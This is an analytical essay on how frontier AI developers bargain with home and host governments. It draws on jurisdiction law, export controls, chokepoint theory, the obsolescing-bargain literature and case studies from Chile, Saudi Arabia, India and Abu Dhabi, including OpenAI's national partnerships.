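# AI developers and governments at home and abroad: control, independence and state backing

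## Companies, home governments and host governments

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They sell to foreign customers, rent or build data centres abroad, employ foreigners and raise foreign money, so more than one government has power over them. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters and legal seat. A host government is that of any other country where the company sells products, builds facilities or employs people. Scholars of multinational companies have studied for decades how companies, home governments and host governments deal with one another, mostly in older industries such as oil and mining.

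Suppose a company in California sells Kenya's health ministry access to a model that it runs in a data centre in Sweden. The United States can give the company orders because its legal seat, its directors and probably most of its money are there. Sweden can inspect the data centre, cut off its power or remove its machines. Only the customer is in Kenya, but the Kenyan government can cancel the contract, forbid the ministry to send patient records abroad or have local networks block the service. If the chips in Sweden are American, the United States also has a claim to authority through them, which it would keep even if the company moved its headquarters to Stockholm.

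Seven things cross borders when a developer works abroad, and governments reach each of them differently.

| What crosses the border | Which governments can reach it |
|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | The home government, by an order to the company; the government where the servers stand; the user's government, by blocking the service |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | The home government before they leave; afterwards mainly the government of the place where a copy sits |
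| Chips | The exporting country, through licences; the United States also for many foreign-made chips; the host once they arrive |
| Data centres | The government of the territory, through permits, electricity and, in the last resort, seizure |
| Staff | The government of the place where they work; the United States also when they handle American technology |
| Data | The government where the data sit; any government with authority over the company that holds them; the customer's government, by forbidding their transfer |
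| Capital | The investor's government and the recipient's, either of which can forbid the deal |

When a ministry rents remote access to a model, the company can cut off the service, and anyone with authority over the company can make it do so. But anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model themselves, and an order to the developer can't recover that copy.

### The grounds on which states claim authority

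Extraterritorial jurisdiction is a state's authority over people and things outside its territory. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body that works to codify international law, divides jurisdiction into the authority to make rules, to judge cases and to enforce. Each has different limits. The *Lotus* case of 1927 arose after a French ship reached Istanbul and Turkey prosecuted a French national from the ship over the deaths of Turkish nationals at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But the court left states wide discretion to apply their own law, within their own territory, to things that people did abroad.

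The US government can make rules about what happens in a company's data centre in Sweden, but it cannot send agents there to enforce them. It has to act on people and property already within its reach. This hardly limits it when the company's directors and money are in California, which is why the home government usually has the most power over a company.

States claim authority over AI developers on four grounds, including territory and nationality. Territory is the oldest, and states have extended it through the effects doctrine, under which a state claims authority over foreign conduct that has a substantial effect within its borders. A company's nationality is nearly as secure a ground, since the International Law Commission counts corporations, like ships and aircraft, among the nationals whose conduct abroad a state may regulate.

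The user's nationality is a less familiar ground for jurisdiction. One principle of international law allows a state to act when someone abroad injures its nationals, and the Commission reports that this principle has gained acceptance. American export law instead uses nationality to distinguish among foreigners. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part of the rules administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer who shows controlled source code to a Brazilian colleague in San Francisco has legally exported it to Brazil. If the same two people meet in the company's London office, the release is a deemed reexport, though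 the rules exempt many regular employees whose employers screen them.

Finally, a government can claim jurisdiction based on the origin of the technology. The American rules cover "all U.S. origin items wherever located". They also cover many foreign-made goods if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, generally 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations and 25 per cent for others. For some items, any amount is enough. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, even a foreign-made item that contains nothing American can fall under American law if its maker used specified American technology or software, or a plant that is itself a product of such technology. The United States can therefore claim authority over the sale of a chip by a foreign factory to a foreign buyer.

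The Commission's list of general principles does not include origin. A government that defends such a rule must rely on another ground, most plausibly the protective principle, which covers foreign acts that threaten a state's fundamental interests. Other governments need not accept this argument. By their own terms, the rules do not relieve anyone who complies with them of duties under foreign law, so a company can be obliged to obey two governments at once.

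An item can fall under the American export rules without needing a licence, because separate provisions determine when one is required. The rules exclude published information and software, so they seem not to cover weights that a company posts for anyone to download. Remote access fits the rules' definitions awkwardly, since these cover shipping items and releasing technology or source code, and a user who sends a question to a hosted model receives neither the weights nor the code.

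### Bargaining on three sides

Legal authority settles who may give a company orders, but whether the company obeys, and what it gets in return, depends on bargaining. The standard account of this bargaining is *Rival States, Rival Firms* (Strange, Stopford and Henley, 1991), which described diplomacy as a triangle. States had always negotiated with each other, but now they also negotiated with companies, and companies negotiated with one another over matters that used to belong to foreign ministries. In *States, Firms and Diplomacy*, Strange (1992) therefore urged scholars of international relations to treat firms as actors in world politics.

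At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments dealt both with one another and with companies. Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in his column *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* that national leaders signed pledges to one another on responsible use of AI, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic came to court India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Stargate is the obvious example of companies dealing with one another. Under this plan of January 2025, OpenAI, the software company Oracle, Japan's SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX undertook to build data centres across the United States.

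The triangle rested on the claim that states were now competing more for the means to create wealth on their own territory than for more territory. Stopford and Strange (2009) argued this in *The New Diplomacy*, the opening chapter of the 1991 book in its online edition, and expected industrial policy to begin to override foreign and defence policy. Their detailed material came from Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, all hosts to foreign multinationals, and the claim has held up well for host countries. Stopford (2005), in *Revisiting Rival States*, recalled that governments had gone from suspecting multinationals to offering them generous incentives, and governments that want data centres today behave in much the same way.

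Strange and colleagues' account is weaker on home governments in 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried's report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, describes American policymakers who treat the most capable models as strategic assets and accept burdens on allies and customers to deny China those models. This gives defence policy priority again. Most AI developers also have a clear home country, and their governments act accordingly, whereas Strange and colleagues thought it was getting harder to link a multinational with any one nation.

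Influence also runs from companies to their home governments. *Geopolitical alignments in a fracturing world economy*, in the Journal of Management Studies, points out that a large firm from a small state may have contacts in foreign capitals that the state's own diplomats lack. It also warns that the firm will use these contacts for its own ends, which may differ from the country's.

### Chokepoints

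Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that networks of money, goods and information tend to grow hubs, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if it has laws and agencies that can compel whoever runs the hub.

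Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send payment instructions. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it. SWIFT refused official requests for its data through much of the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served it with subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, and Iran's central bank and other major institutions lost their connection to the international payment system.

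The location of an organisation's servers can affect which governments have power over it. SWIFT was a Belgian organisation with its headquarters in Belgium, but the copy in Virginia brought it within the US government's reach. Farrell and Newman judged that neither the European Union nor the United States could easily have cut off Iran alone. Yet in 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and the European Union opposed new restrictions, SWIFT dropped key Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions.

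AI also has hubs. Froman puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 per cent, with about 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else, but thinks the Chinese figure is probably too low. Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that the United States could monitor the internet but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from it. Export law now gives it a way to cut off access to AI. Fried reports that in June 2026 a US directive suspended all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This control is limited, because at least seven Chinese developers, by a Center for a New American Security count that Fried quotes, make strong models with weights that anyone can download. A ministry that runs one of these models on its own machines can't have its access cut off from abroad, but it has to obtain the machines first.

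### Why the contest need not be zero-sum

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) argues that a state's gain is not always an AI company's loss. It defines power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does, and sorts the possible effects into four modes, each of which works through political, economic and technical means.

A company can weaken a state by resisting its rules, threatening to relocate or keeping its models closed to inspection. Russia used Meta's platforms, for example, to interfere in the 2016 American election, and the platforms also carried uncensored news into Russia until Moscow banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. A state can weaken a company through fines, antitrust suits, export controls or limits on electricity and chips. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, allows fines of up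 to 6 per cent of annual turnover, and its AI Act adds duties on training data and human oversight.

The zero-sum picture leaves out the other two modes, in which state and company both grow stronger. DeepSeek strengthens the Chinese state. It censors answers on the Tiananmen protests and Taiwan, and Singh and Reuel cite reports that its models have gone into government services and surveillance systems. These acts also bring the company customers and official favour. In the United States, the second Trump administration strengthened AI developers by repealing the previous president's order on AI safety and backing Stargate, while the developers promised the country jobs and a lead over China.

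That is enough to refute the strict zero-sum view, but it shows little else. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they offer one case per mode and no measure of power, so their work can't show which mode is common or which effect is strongest when several operate at once. They also leave it unclear how much of the money for Stargate is public. One passage attributes the intended $500 billion to the US Department of Energy, and another attributes it to a public-private partnership that includes OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX. This matters because a government's money creates more dependence than its permission and publicity do.

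Their four modes also do not separate home governments from host governments. Both cases of mutual strengthening involve a company and its home government, while the European Union and Russia are hosts to the companies they restrain. Four hand-picked cases cannot show how common this pattern is, but they give some reason to suspect that a partnership between a company and its home state may disadvantage a host.

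### The developers and their homes

Most frontier developers are based in the United States: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. China has DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, among others. Other countries have few developers. France has Mistral, whose chatbot has a solid share of the French market, and Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN. Froman acknowledges that such companies have an edge in local languages and in the trust of their own governments, but he doubts that this makes up for their lack of scale.

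Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It began as an independent British company and still has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014, and Google's parent, Alphabet, is American. Britain can regulate DeepMind's offices and staff but has no authority over its owner, so for most purposes it is host to an American company that does some of its most important research there. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has a similar structure. It has a European board and staff and operates only on European soil, but its parent company is American, and much of its technology comes from the United States. Froman thinks it may be the closest that America's allies will come to digital sovereignty.

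How far any of these companies can defy a government and withstand the consequences changes over time. Raymond Vernon, for example, argued that a host government's terms get worse once a company has invested money it cannot recover, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. The company's home government can push back on its behalf with diplomacy, trade threats or finance, and may expect something in return. This raises the questions of when AI developers gain room to act independently of governments and when they come to need a government's protection.

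## How bargaining power shifts once a company has invested abroad

Vernon, an economist at Harvard, set out the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on the spread of American companies abroad. The argument fits mines and oil fields best, and later scholars have mostly asked how far it applies to other industries.

According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, the company has the stronger position before it invests. It can invest in another country instead, and it often knows how to extract or make something that nobody in the host country can. The host therefore offers low taxes or other favours. Both sides expect to gain, but the company gets the larger share.

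Once the company has built its mine, most of the money is a sunk investment, which it could not recover by leaving. Meanwhile, the host country needs the company less each year, because local engineers learn the work and local firms become capable of taking it over. If the mine is more profitable than expected and the profits go to shareholders abroad, officials start to regard the original terms as a bad deal. They ask for higher taxes, then perhaps for a share of ownership. The last resort is expropriation, in which the state takes the company's property, with or without compensation.

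Governments also had political reasons to reopen these deals. Oatley (2019), in *The Politics of Multinational Corporations*, points out that former colonies had fought for independence and then found that companies from the old colonial powers still controlled their natural resources.

Vernon did not think the decline was inevitable. He accepted that foreign companies could regain their initial advantage if the industry's technology became more demanding or the efficient size of a plant increased, according to Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987). Kobrin gives the example of oil, where deepwater drilling and extracting the last oil from old fields gave multinationals back some of their bargaining power.

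### The bargain in numbers

The outcome of a bargain depends heavily on what each side could do alone. Suppose, for example, that a project will yield 100 and the company must spend 40 to build it. Economists often assume that each party to a bargain gets its outside option, meaning what it would have without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

Before building, the company can keep its 40, and the host has nothing. The agreement adds 60, so each side gains 30. The company must receive 70, with 40 to cover its costs and 30 as its gain.

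Now suppose the company has built the project and the host asks to renegotiate. If the company left, it could salvage equipment worth 10, and the host could run the project alone and earn 60. Together they would have 70 without an agreement and 100 with one, so only 30 is left to split. The company receives its 10 plus half of the 30, which is 25. It has spent 40, so it loses 15.

The result changes if the host could earn only 5 alone and the company could salvage 25. An agreement then adds 70, and the company receives 25 plus half of that 70, or 60 in total, for a gain of 20.

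| Situation | Company's outside option | Host's outside option | Company receives | Company's gain after spending 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| After building, host can run the project | 10 | 60 | 25 | −15 |
| After building, host needs the company | 25 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| After building, a rival can replace the company | 25 | 60 | 32.5 | −7.5 |

In every row the company receives 50 plus half the difference between its own outside option and the host's. Each extra unit the host could earn without the company therefore reduces what the company receives by half a unit. The company recovers its 40 only if the host's outside option exceeds its own by no more than 20. Even in the third row it does worse than the 30 it expected at entry, because it can no longer get back all its money.

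The third row resembles a service that needs the company's continuing input. If an AI developer keeps its model on its own servers abroad, a host that seizes the local office gets desks and a customer list. If the host has a working system on its own territory but the system loses value without repairs and new versions, its outside option starts high and then falls. (A data centre is closer to a mine, since the building and the chips stay where they are.)

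A company's continuing input protects it only if the host can't get something similar elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the host still can't run the project alone, but a rival company would step in and leave the host with 60. The first company then loses money, even though it can salvage as much as before. An AI developer with several close competitors, some of which release their model weights for free, is closer to this position than its technical secrets would suggest.

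Hosts do not always press their advantage, because doing so can deter later investment. In the same example, a company that foresees receiving 25 will not spend 40, and the host loses the 30 it would have had under the original deal. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* analyses the conflict between the short-term gain from taking a project and the long-term interest in attracting more. Renegotiation raises the host's receipts from 30 to 75, a gain of 45, but two more projects on the original terms would bring it 60. A patient government that expects those projects should leave the first company alone, while one that is short of cash or expects no further investors has much less reason to.

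### Copper, oil and computers

Chile, Saudi Arabia and India each forced down the share that American companies held, or tried to.

| Company | Host | The American share |
|---|---|---|
| Kennecott, El Teniente copper mine | Chile | 100 per cent until 1967, then 49 per cent, and nothing after 1971 |
| Anaconda, its main copper mines | Chile | 100 per cent until 1969, then 49 per cent, and nothing after 1971 |
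| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | All of the company but only half of the profits from 1950; 75 per cent of the company in 1973, 40 per cent in 1974 and nothing from 1980 |
| IBM's Indian business | India | 100 per cent until IBM left in 1978; the government had asked it to go down to 40 per cent |

Chile's copper mines are the textbook case of this shift. In the late 1960s President Eduardo Frei's government bought majority stakes in the largest mines, and in 1971, under Salvador Allende, Congress amended the constitution and the state took the rest. Eden and colleagues, summarising Theodore Moran's study of the two main companies, write that Kennecott won nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda had no domestic allies and received nothing, although the military government that overthrew Allende later settled with it.

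Kennecott had lowered its host's outside option by bringing foreign lenders and customers into the expansion of its mine. Chile could not take the mine without paying unless it was also willing to quarrel with them. Moran concluded that companies in resource industries could reduce their exposure this way. But two companies are weak evidence for this conclusion, and they differed in more than their alliances. Anaconda also relied on Chile for a much larger share of its copper.

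The four American oil companies that owned Aramco lost their position more slowly. A 1950 deal left them all the shares but gave the Saudi government half the profits. The government took another 30 years to reach full ownership, and it paid for what it acquired. The American companies went on buying Saudi oil and supplying technical staff. This is roughly the decline that Vernon described, except that the companies stayed on and remained useful to the host government.

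Saudi Arabia did not bargain in isolation. Kobrin argued in an earlier article that oil nationalisations spread from one country to another. If so, a company's terms in one host country depend partly on what other hosts have recently won, and how long ago the company invested explains only some of the change in those terms.

IBM's departure from India fits the theory less well. A 1973 law required most foreign companies to reduce their holdings in Indian businesses to 40 per cent. IBM insisted on full ownership, as it did in other countries, and left in 1978 when the government would not give way. If IBM had accepted 40 per cent in India, other governments could have asked for the same.

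India had also become less dependent on IBM. In his 1982 study *Between Dependency and Autonomy*, Joseph Grieco linked India's stronger position to its growing domestic capacity and wider choice of foreign suppliers. A state-owned company took over the servicing of IBM's machines, and Burroughs, another American computer maker, accepted a joint venture. IBM had been leasing old, reconditioned computers to Indian customers, so it was not offering the newest technology in exchange for its ownership rights.

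Exits like this one are also possible in the simple bargaining model. If the two sides' outside options are together worth more than the project, no division of the proceeds can satisfy both. IBM could recover most of what it cared about by leaving, and India could find other suppliers, so neither had to give in.

### Testing the theory in manufacturing

Case studies of copper and oil cannot show whether bargains decay in other industries, so in the 1980s several scholars compared large numbers of subsidiaries. They mostly measured how well the foreign parent had bargained by the share of the subsidiary it owned.

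*Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (Fagre and Wells, 1982) studied American subsidiaries in developing countries. It adjusted each company's ownership share for the share the company probably wanted, estimated from its average in Europe, where governments rarely restricted ownership. It also adjusted for the average American share in the host country. Foreign ownership varied with the company's level of technology, how distinctive and diverse its products were, how much the subsidiary exported to other parts of the same company, and how many other multinationals competed with it, though some of these relationships were not simple.

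The size of the investment did not appear to matter, but Fagre and Wells also found that many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules, so part of the advantage of size may come from the choice of country. A later study by Vachani, of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985, separated success in one negotiation from the trend over several. It found that, over the longer run, both larger investments and advanced technology did help companies keep their terms.

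Lecraw (1984), in *Bargaining Power, Ownership, and Profitability of Transnational Corporations in Developing Countries*, used a smaller sample, from six industries in five countries, and a more careful measure. He treated the highest ownership share a company held anywhere as that company's goal, and the lowest share any company held in a country as that government's goal. He then divided the gap between the actual share and the government's goal by the gap between the company's goal and the actual share.

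Kobrin illustrates why this matters with a company that owns 60 per cent of its subsidiary. If the company wanted 100 per cent and the government wanted it to have 50, its score on this measure is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. If it wanted 66 per cent and the government wanted it to have 40, its score is 20 divided by 6, or about 3.3. The company owns the same share in both cases, but it has done badly in the first and got most of what it wanted in the second.

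In Lecraw's sample, companies with more bargaining power held larger shares in their subsidiaries. However, the relationship between ownership and success was J-shaped, with subsidiaries doing well from the company's point of view at both high and low levels of ownership. Success was directly related to control over the critical parts of the operation. A company can apparently give up many of its shares and still do well if it keeps that control. For an AI developer, the critical parts might be the model weights and the right to decide who gets updates, so a host country that obtains a majority of a local joint venture may have gained less than its shareholding suggests.

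Kobrin asked most directly whether the bargain decays in manufacturing. He began with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He left out oil and mining companies, conglomerates and industries such as aircraft that mainly export, and ended with data on 563 subsidiaries in 49 developing countries. His statistical method accounted for the 100 per cent limit on ownership. About a third of the subsidiaries were in Mexico and Brazil, but he checked and concluded that those two countries did not explain the results.

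He found that relative bargaining power explained ownership in manufacturing, but that the company's power did not decline automatically as it did in natural resources. Power could shift to the host when the technology was mature and the subsidiary was only loosely tied into the company's worldwide production. Where technology kept changing and global integration was spreading, the company's relative power declined very slowly and could even increase.

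IBM's experience in India is less of an exception to this than it seems, because the technology in its Indian business was old. The Mexican car industry also fits. According to Eden and colleagues, Bennett and Sharpe found that the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market. The carmakers gained power once they had ties to local suppliers and dealers and could promise more technology, which is the reverse of Vernon's sequence.

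Kobrin's study is the best of these tests, but it compares many subsidiaries rather than following the same bargains for decades. It also judges who won by ownership, an uncertain measure because a company with half of a joint venture in a rich country has often chosen that share itself. Kobrin cites a survey of joint ventures in which 57 per cent of respondents in developing countries gave government pressure as a motive, compared with 17 per cent in rich countries. The need for a partner's skills was a motive for 38 per cent in developing countries and 64 per cent in rich ones.

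These results give some reason to expect that AI developers will keep the terms they negotiate with host governments for longer than mining companies did, because their technology changes quickly and they can run one model for customers in many countries. But this depends on the developers staying ahead of what the host could get from others, and none of these studies covers a service delivered from abroad without a local factory.

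### Bargaining between governments, and bargaining that never ends

By 2001 many scholars thought that Vernon's model described something that no longer happened. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing 'Bargaining Model'?*, argued that the model left out dealings between governments. He described two tiers of bargaining. In the first, home and host governments negotiate general rules on foreign investment, directly or through international institutions. In the second, the company and the host government bargain over a particular project within those rules. How far the first tier opens a country to foreign investors depends on the two countries and the industry.

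Investment treaties are an obvious product of the first tier, and they address the hold-up problem directly. If a treaty prevents the host from changing the terms later, the company in the example can expect its 70 and will build. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, a theoretical study, examines why a country would accept such a limit on its freedom. It concludes that a small number of poor countries can tip the rest from none signing to all signing, which leaves all of them worse off.

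The two tiers describe AI developers reasonably well. When a data centre needs American chips that require an American licence, much of what the company can offer a host depends on what the home and host governments have already agreed, so part of the company's bargaining power comes from its home government.

Eden and colleagues revised the model in another direction. They accepted that many bargains never decayed and that few governments still negotiated over entry, apart from cities and regions that offered financial incentives to compete for investors. But they argued that companies and governments kept bargaining after entry over many kinds of policy, often for a whole industry at once. What each side could achieve depended on its goals, how much the other side wanted its resources, and its constraints, such as trade agreements or a shortage of foreign currency for a government, or existing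 contracts for a company. They call this the political bargaining model and treat Vernon's version as a rare special case.

A government's bargain with foreign investors can change when rival companies arrive. Eden and Molot (2002) studied the Canadian car industry, where the three big American carmakers had become insiders with privileged access to the market. When Asian carmakers arrived, the government had to negotiate with two rival groups of investors, and its earlier promises to the first group limited what it could offer the second. A country that gives one AI developer preferential access to electricity or public contracts may later have the same difficulty with that developer's rivals.

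Host governments sometimes try to change the terms and fail, as Canada did with its National Energy Program. Foreign oil companies moved drilling rigs out of the country, cancelled new investments and enlisted the US government's help, and the program was defeated. Although their investment in the oil fields was sunk, the companies could still move the rigs and withhold future spending. Most companies have both sunk investments and resources they can still move or withhold, and their bargaining power after entry depends on how much the host still needs those resources.

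However, the political bargaining model is so broad that it is hard to test. Eden and colleagues predict that the outcome will favour the side with more actual bargaining power, and they define the winner as the side that comes closest to its goals. Unless researchers can measure power before they see who won, nearly any outcome will fit the model. Vernon's original claim was sometimes wrong, but it was narrower and easier to test.

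The old kind of bargain had not disappeared either. Vernon predicted in 1998 that the friendly relations of the 1990s would not last and that governments would again ask what foreign companies had recently done for them. By 2004, Eden and colleagues already saw signs of this in Russia and Venezuela, which had recently turned against foreign companies.

### Why a host may restrict ownership when it depends on a foreign headquarters

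In the example above, a company is safer when the host needs its continuing input. *Who Can Control Our Firms?* (Adão and Kooi, 2026) shows why the same dependence can lead a government to restrict foreign ownership. In the paper's model, the government worries less about the company than about the foreign government behind it.

In the model, a firm combines ordinary labour, specialised local work and services from a headquarters, such as management, design or technical know-how. No court can verify how much of these services the headquarters provided, so neither a private contract nor a government regulation can fix the amount. The firm can choose a domestic or a foreign headquarters, and it can either belong to that headquarters or buy its services at arm's length. A headquarters that owns the firm keeps more of the proceeds, so it contributes more, and the firm relies on it more.

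With no danger of conflict, the host government could do no better than leave these choices to firms. Adão and Kooi then add a possible crisis in which the foreign government makes a demand. If the host refuses, it loses access to foreign headquarters services and its defence needs rise. Firms that relied on those services can improvise replacements but produce less. The foreign government therefore demands the largest payment the host would make to avoid this loss, and the host pays.

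The size of the payment depends on the damage a conflict would do, even though no conflict ever takes place in the model. An individual firm ignores its effect on the payment when it chooses its owner, because that effect is tiny and taxpayers bear the cost. The government would like to limit reliance on the foreign headquarters directly, but it can't observe that reliance, so it restricts ownership, which it can observe.

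The best restriction on a firm, as a share of its revenue, equals the probability of a crisis multiplied by (1 − λΔ). Here λ is the value of the firm's product in conflict relative to its value in peace, and Δ is the share of its output that the firm could still produce if the crisis cut it off. In an invented example, the probability of a crisis is 10 per cent and the product is worth 1.2 times as much in conflict as in peace. A foreign-owned firm that could keep up half of its output should then face a burden of 4 per cent of revenue. For a firm that buys foreign services at arm's length and could keep up three-quarters, the figure is 1 per cent. A firm with a domestic headquarters loses no output, so its figure is minus 2 per cent and the government should encourage it.

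Adão and Kooi also consider a version in which domestic ownership matters for the simpler reason that a government can more easily punish domestic firms for weakening its position abroad.

Adão and Kooi test the theory on the United States as a host country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. They counted the cases that companies filed with it from 2021 to 2024 in 85 manufacturing industries. Companies filed more cases in industries that sell more to the military, directly or through suppliers, and in industries that depend more on inputs that are hard to specify in a contract. Industries with both traits had especially many filings. Together these factors explain 53 per cent of the variation between industries.

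The pattern is fairly clear, but its strength is uncertain. The effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in defence demand is 0.469 standard deviations of filings in the paper's text but 0.505 in its table. For inputs that are hard to specify, the text gives 0.103 and the table 0.275, a large difference. The estimate for defence demand fell to 0.118 when Adão and Kooi added controls and extended the sample to 292 industries, including services. This lower estimate matters for AI because AI is mostly a service.

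Filings are also an imperfect measure of restriction. Most are voluntary, and companies make them because clearance protects them from a later review. In 2024, 31 per cent of short-form filings were mandatory, and 16 of the 209 full notices ended with conditions on the deal. A high count in an industry may partly reflect strong foreign interest in buying its companies, although the results hold when Adão and Kooi control for the number of foreign takeovers.

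Even so, their model includes a fear that Vernon's does not. A host government can fear that a foreign company will withdraw, either by choice or on its home government's orders, and this fear is greatest where the company's contribution is hardest to replace. An AI developer that protects itself from expropriation by keeping its AI model and engineers at home gives host governments this reason to limit their reliance on it. Restrictions on ownership would do little where a ministry only rents access from abroad and there is no local firm to own. A government in that position would have to restrict what its ministries buy or insist on a copy of the AI model that it can run itself.

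## What AI developers and host governments exchange

An AI developer that enters a foreign market brings its models and their updates, engineers who adapt the models to local work, training for staff and sometimes investment. The host government can offer customers, electricity, land, permits and capital. Its endorsement can also give the company legitimacy, which makes it easier to approach other governments.

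OpenAI has turned this exchange into a programme, OpenAI for Countries. Its first partnership, announced in May 2025, was a data centre project in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the programme as help for governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning AI capacity that a state controls at one or more levels, such as data, computing power, operation or training. OpenAI initially aimed for ten partnerships, which it coordinates with the US government. The partnerships vary considerably. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, while George Osborne, who runs the programme, has courted Canada for data centres, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*.

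OpenAI needs some of what host governments have. Rod Solaimani, its policy lead for the region, told the Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), that talks with the United Arab Emirates began in 2023 with the question of whether there would be enough chips and energy to meet demand. Abu Dhabi also has money. Its AI fund MGX took part in a $6.6 billion sale of OpenAI shares, according to Wamda's *Abu Dhabi's MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* (2025), although the money went to employees and early investors, not to OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that MGX also co-led a funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. The emirate now has a stake in two rival suppliers. A minority shareholding gives it part of any profits, but probably no power to keep a model running.

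### Abu Dhabi and Chile

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi and attended the emirate's main oil conference. CNA's *Abu Dhabi's ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* reports that ExxonMobil and Chevron had just cancelled their executives' trips because of security fears. That made Altman's attendance valuable to the host. OpenAI signed four agreements, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* describes in detail. Three include Inception42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42.

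| Parties besides OpenAI | Purpose | Announced duration |
|---|---|---|
| ADNOC (the state oil company) and G42, through Inception42 | AI agents that help plan oil fields and value crude oil | Several years |
| Abu Dhabi government | Regulations in a form that AI systems can use to help officials check permits and certificates | None given |
| Mubadala (a state investor) and Inception42 | Investment analysis and risk assessment | None given |
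| Inception42 | AI for government, large companies and education | Five years |

The models for ADNOC and the government project will run on chips in Emirati data centres. This keeps the processing inside the country, but OpenAI still supplies the models, and none of the announcements mentions Abu Dhabi receiving the weights to use as it likes.

The announcements also mix existing projects with ambitions. Abu Dhabi wants to become the first "AI-native" government, but The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reports only one pilot so far, on food imports. Officials there still make the final decisions. ADNOC expects to prepare field plans in hours rather than months, but its earlier use of OpenAI's products is better established. According to Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel*, more than 40,000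 employees have ChatGPT Enterprise, and over 97 per cent have taken it up.

The parties to the five-year agreement have published no prices, minimum purchases or penalties for leaving early, so outsiders can't tell how tightly it binds them. ADNOC may find it harder to give up a system its staff use every day than to end the contract.

Chile's deal with OpenAI of 17 November commits both sides to much less. Chile's science minister signed a memorandum of understanding to explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, training civil servants and helping startups. OpenAI states that the memorandum "sets no investment or purchasing commitment" and that the parties will agree on activities, resources and access to technology separately. A joint task force is to draw up a first plan. The US Commerce Department supports the deal through its programme to promote American AI exports.

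Chile and OpenAI therefore both have little to lose so far. The memorandum may still matter if the trained officials and the startups get used to OpenAI's products before the ministry decides what to buy. Chile has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, so it could also bring in other suppliers.

### Whose investment is sunk

The Decoder reports that G42 pays for Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and Oracle operate it. In Vernon's account, by contrast, the foreign company paid for the mine. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, which OpenAI expected to open in 2026, would cost about $8 billion, and the Emirati side would carry most of the risk.

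| Asset | Who pays for it in Abu Dhabi | What happens if the parties fall out |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power supply | G42 | They stay, and another company could use them |
| Chips | G42 | They stay but lose value quickly, and new ones need American licences |
| Models and updates | OpenAI | OpenAI can stop the updates and probably the service |
| Trained staff and adapted working methods | Both sides | They stay but may be worth less with another company's models |

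OpenAI does not have complete control over a model that runs in Abu Dhabi, because a working copy of the weights has to be on the machines there. A government that seized the machines might try to extract that copy. If it succeeded, it would still gain much less than Chile did by taking over a copper mine. It would have one ageing model without OpenAI's engineers, and it would probably receive no more American chips.

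There is no strong reason to expect these bargains to decay as the oil concessions did, because the host has paid for the fixed assets and needs the company's later contributions to get the most out of them. The host therefore has at least as much reason as the company to fear a worse deal after construction, unlike in the worked example of a mine, where that fear was the foreign company's.

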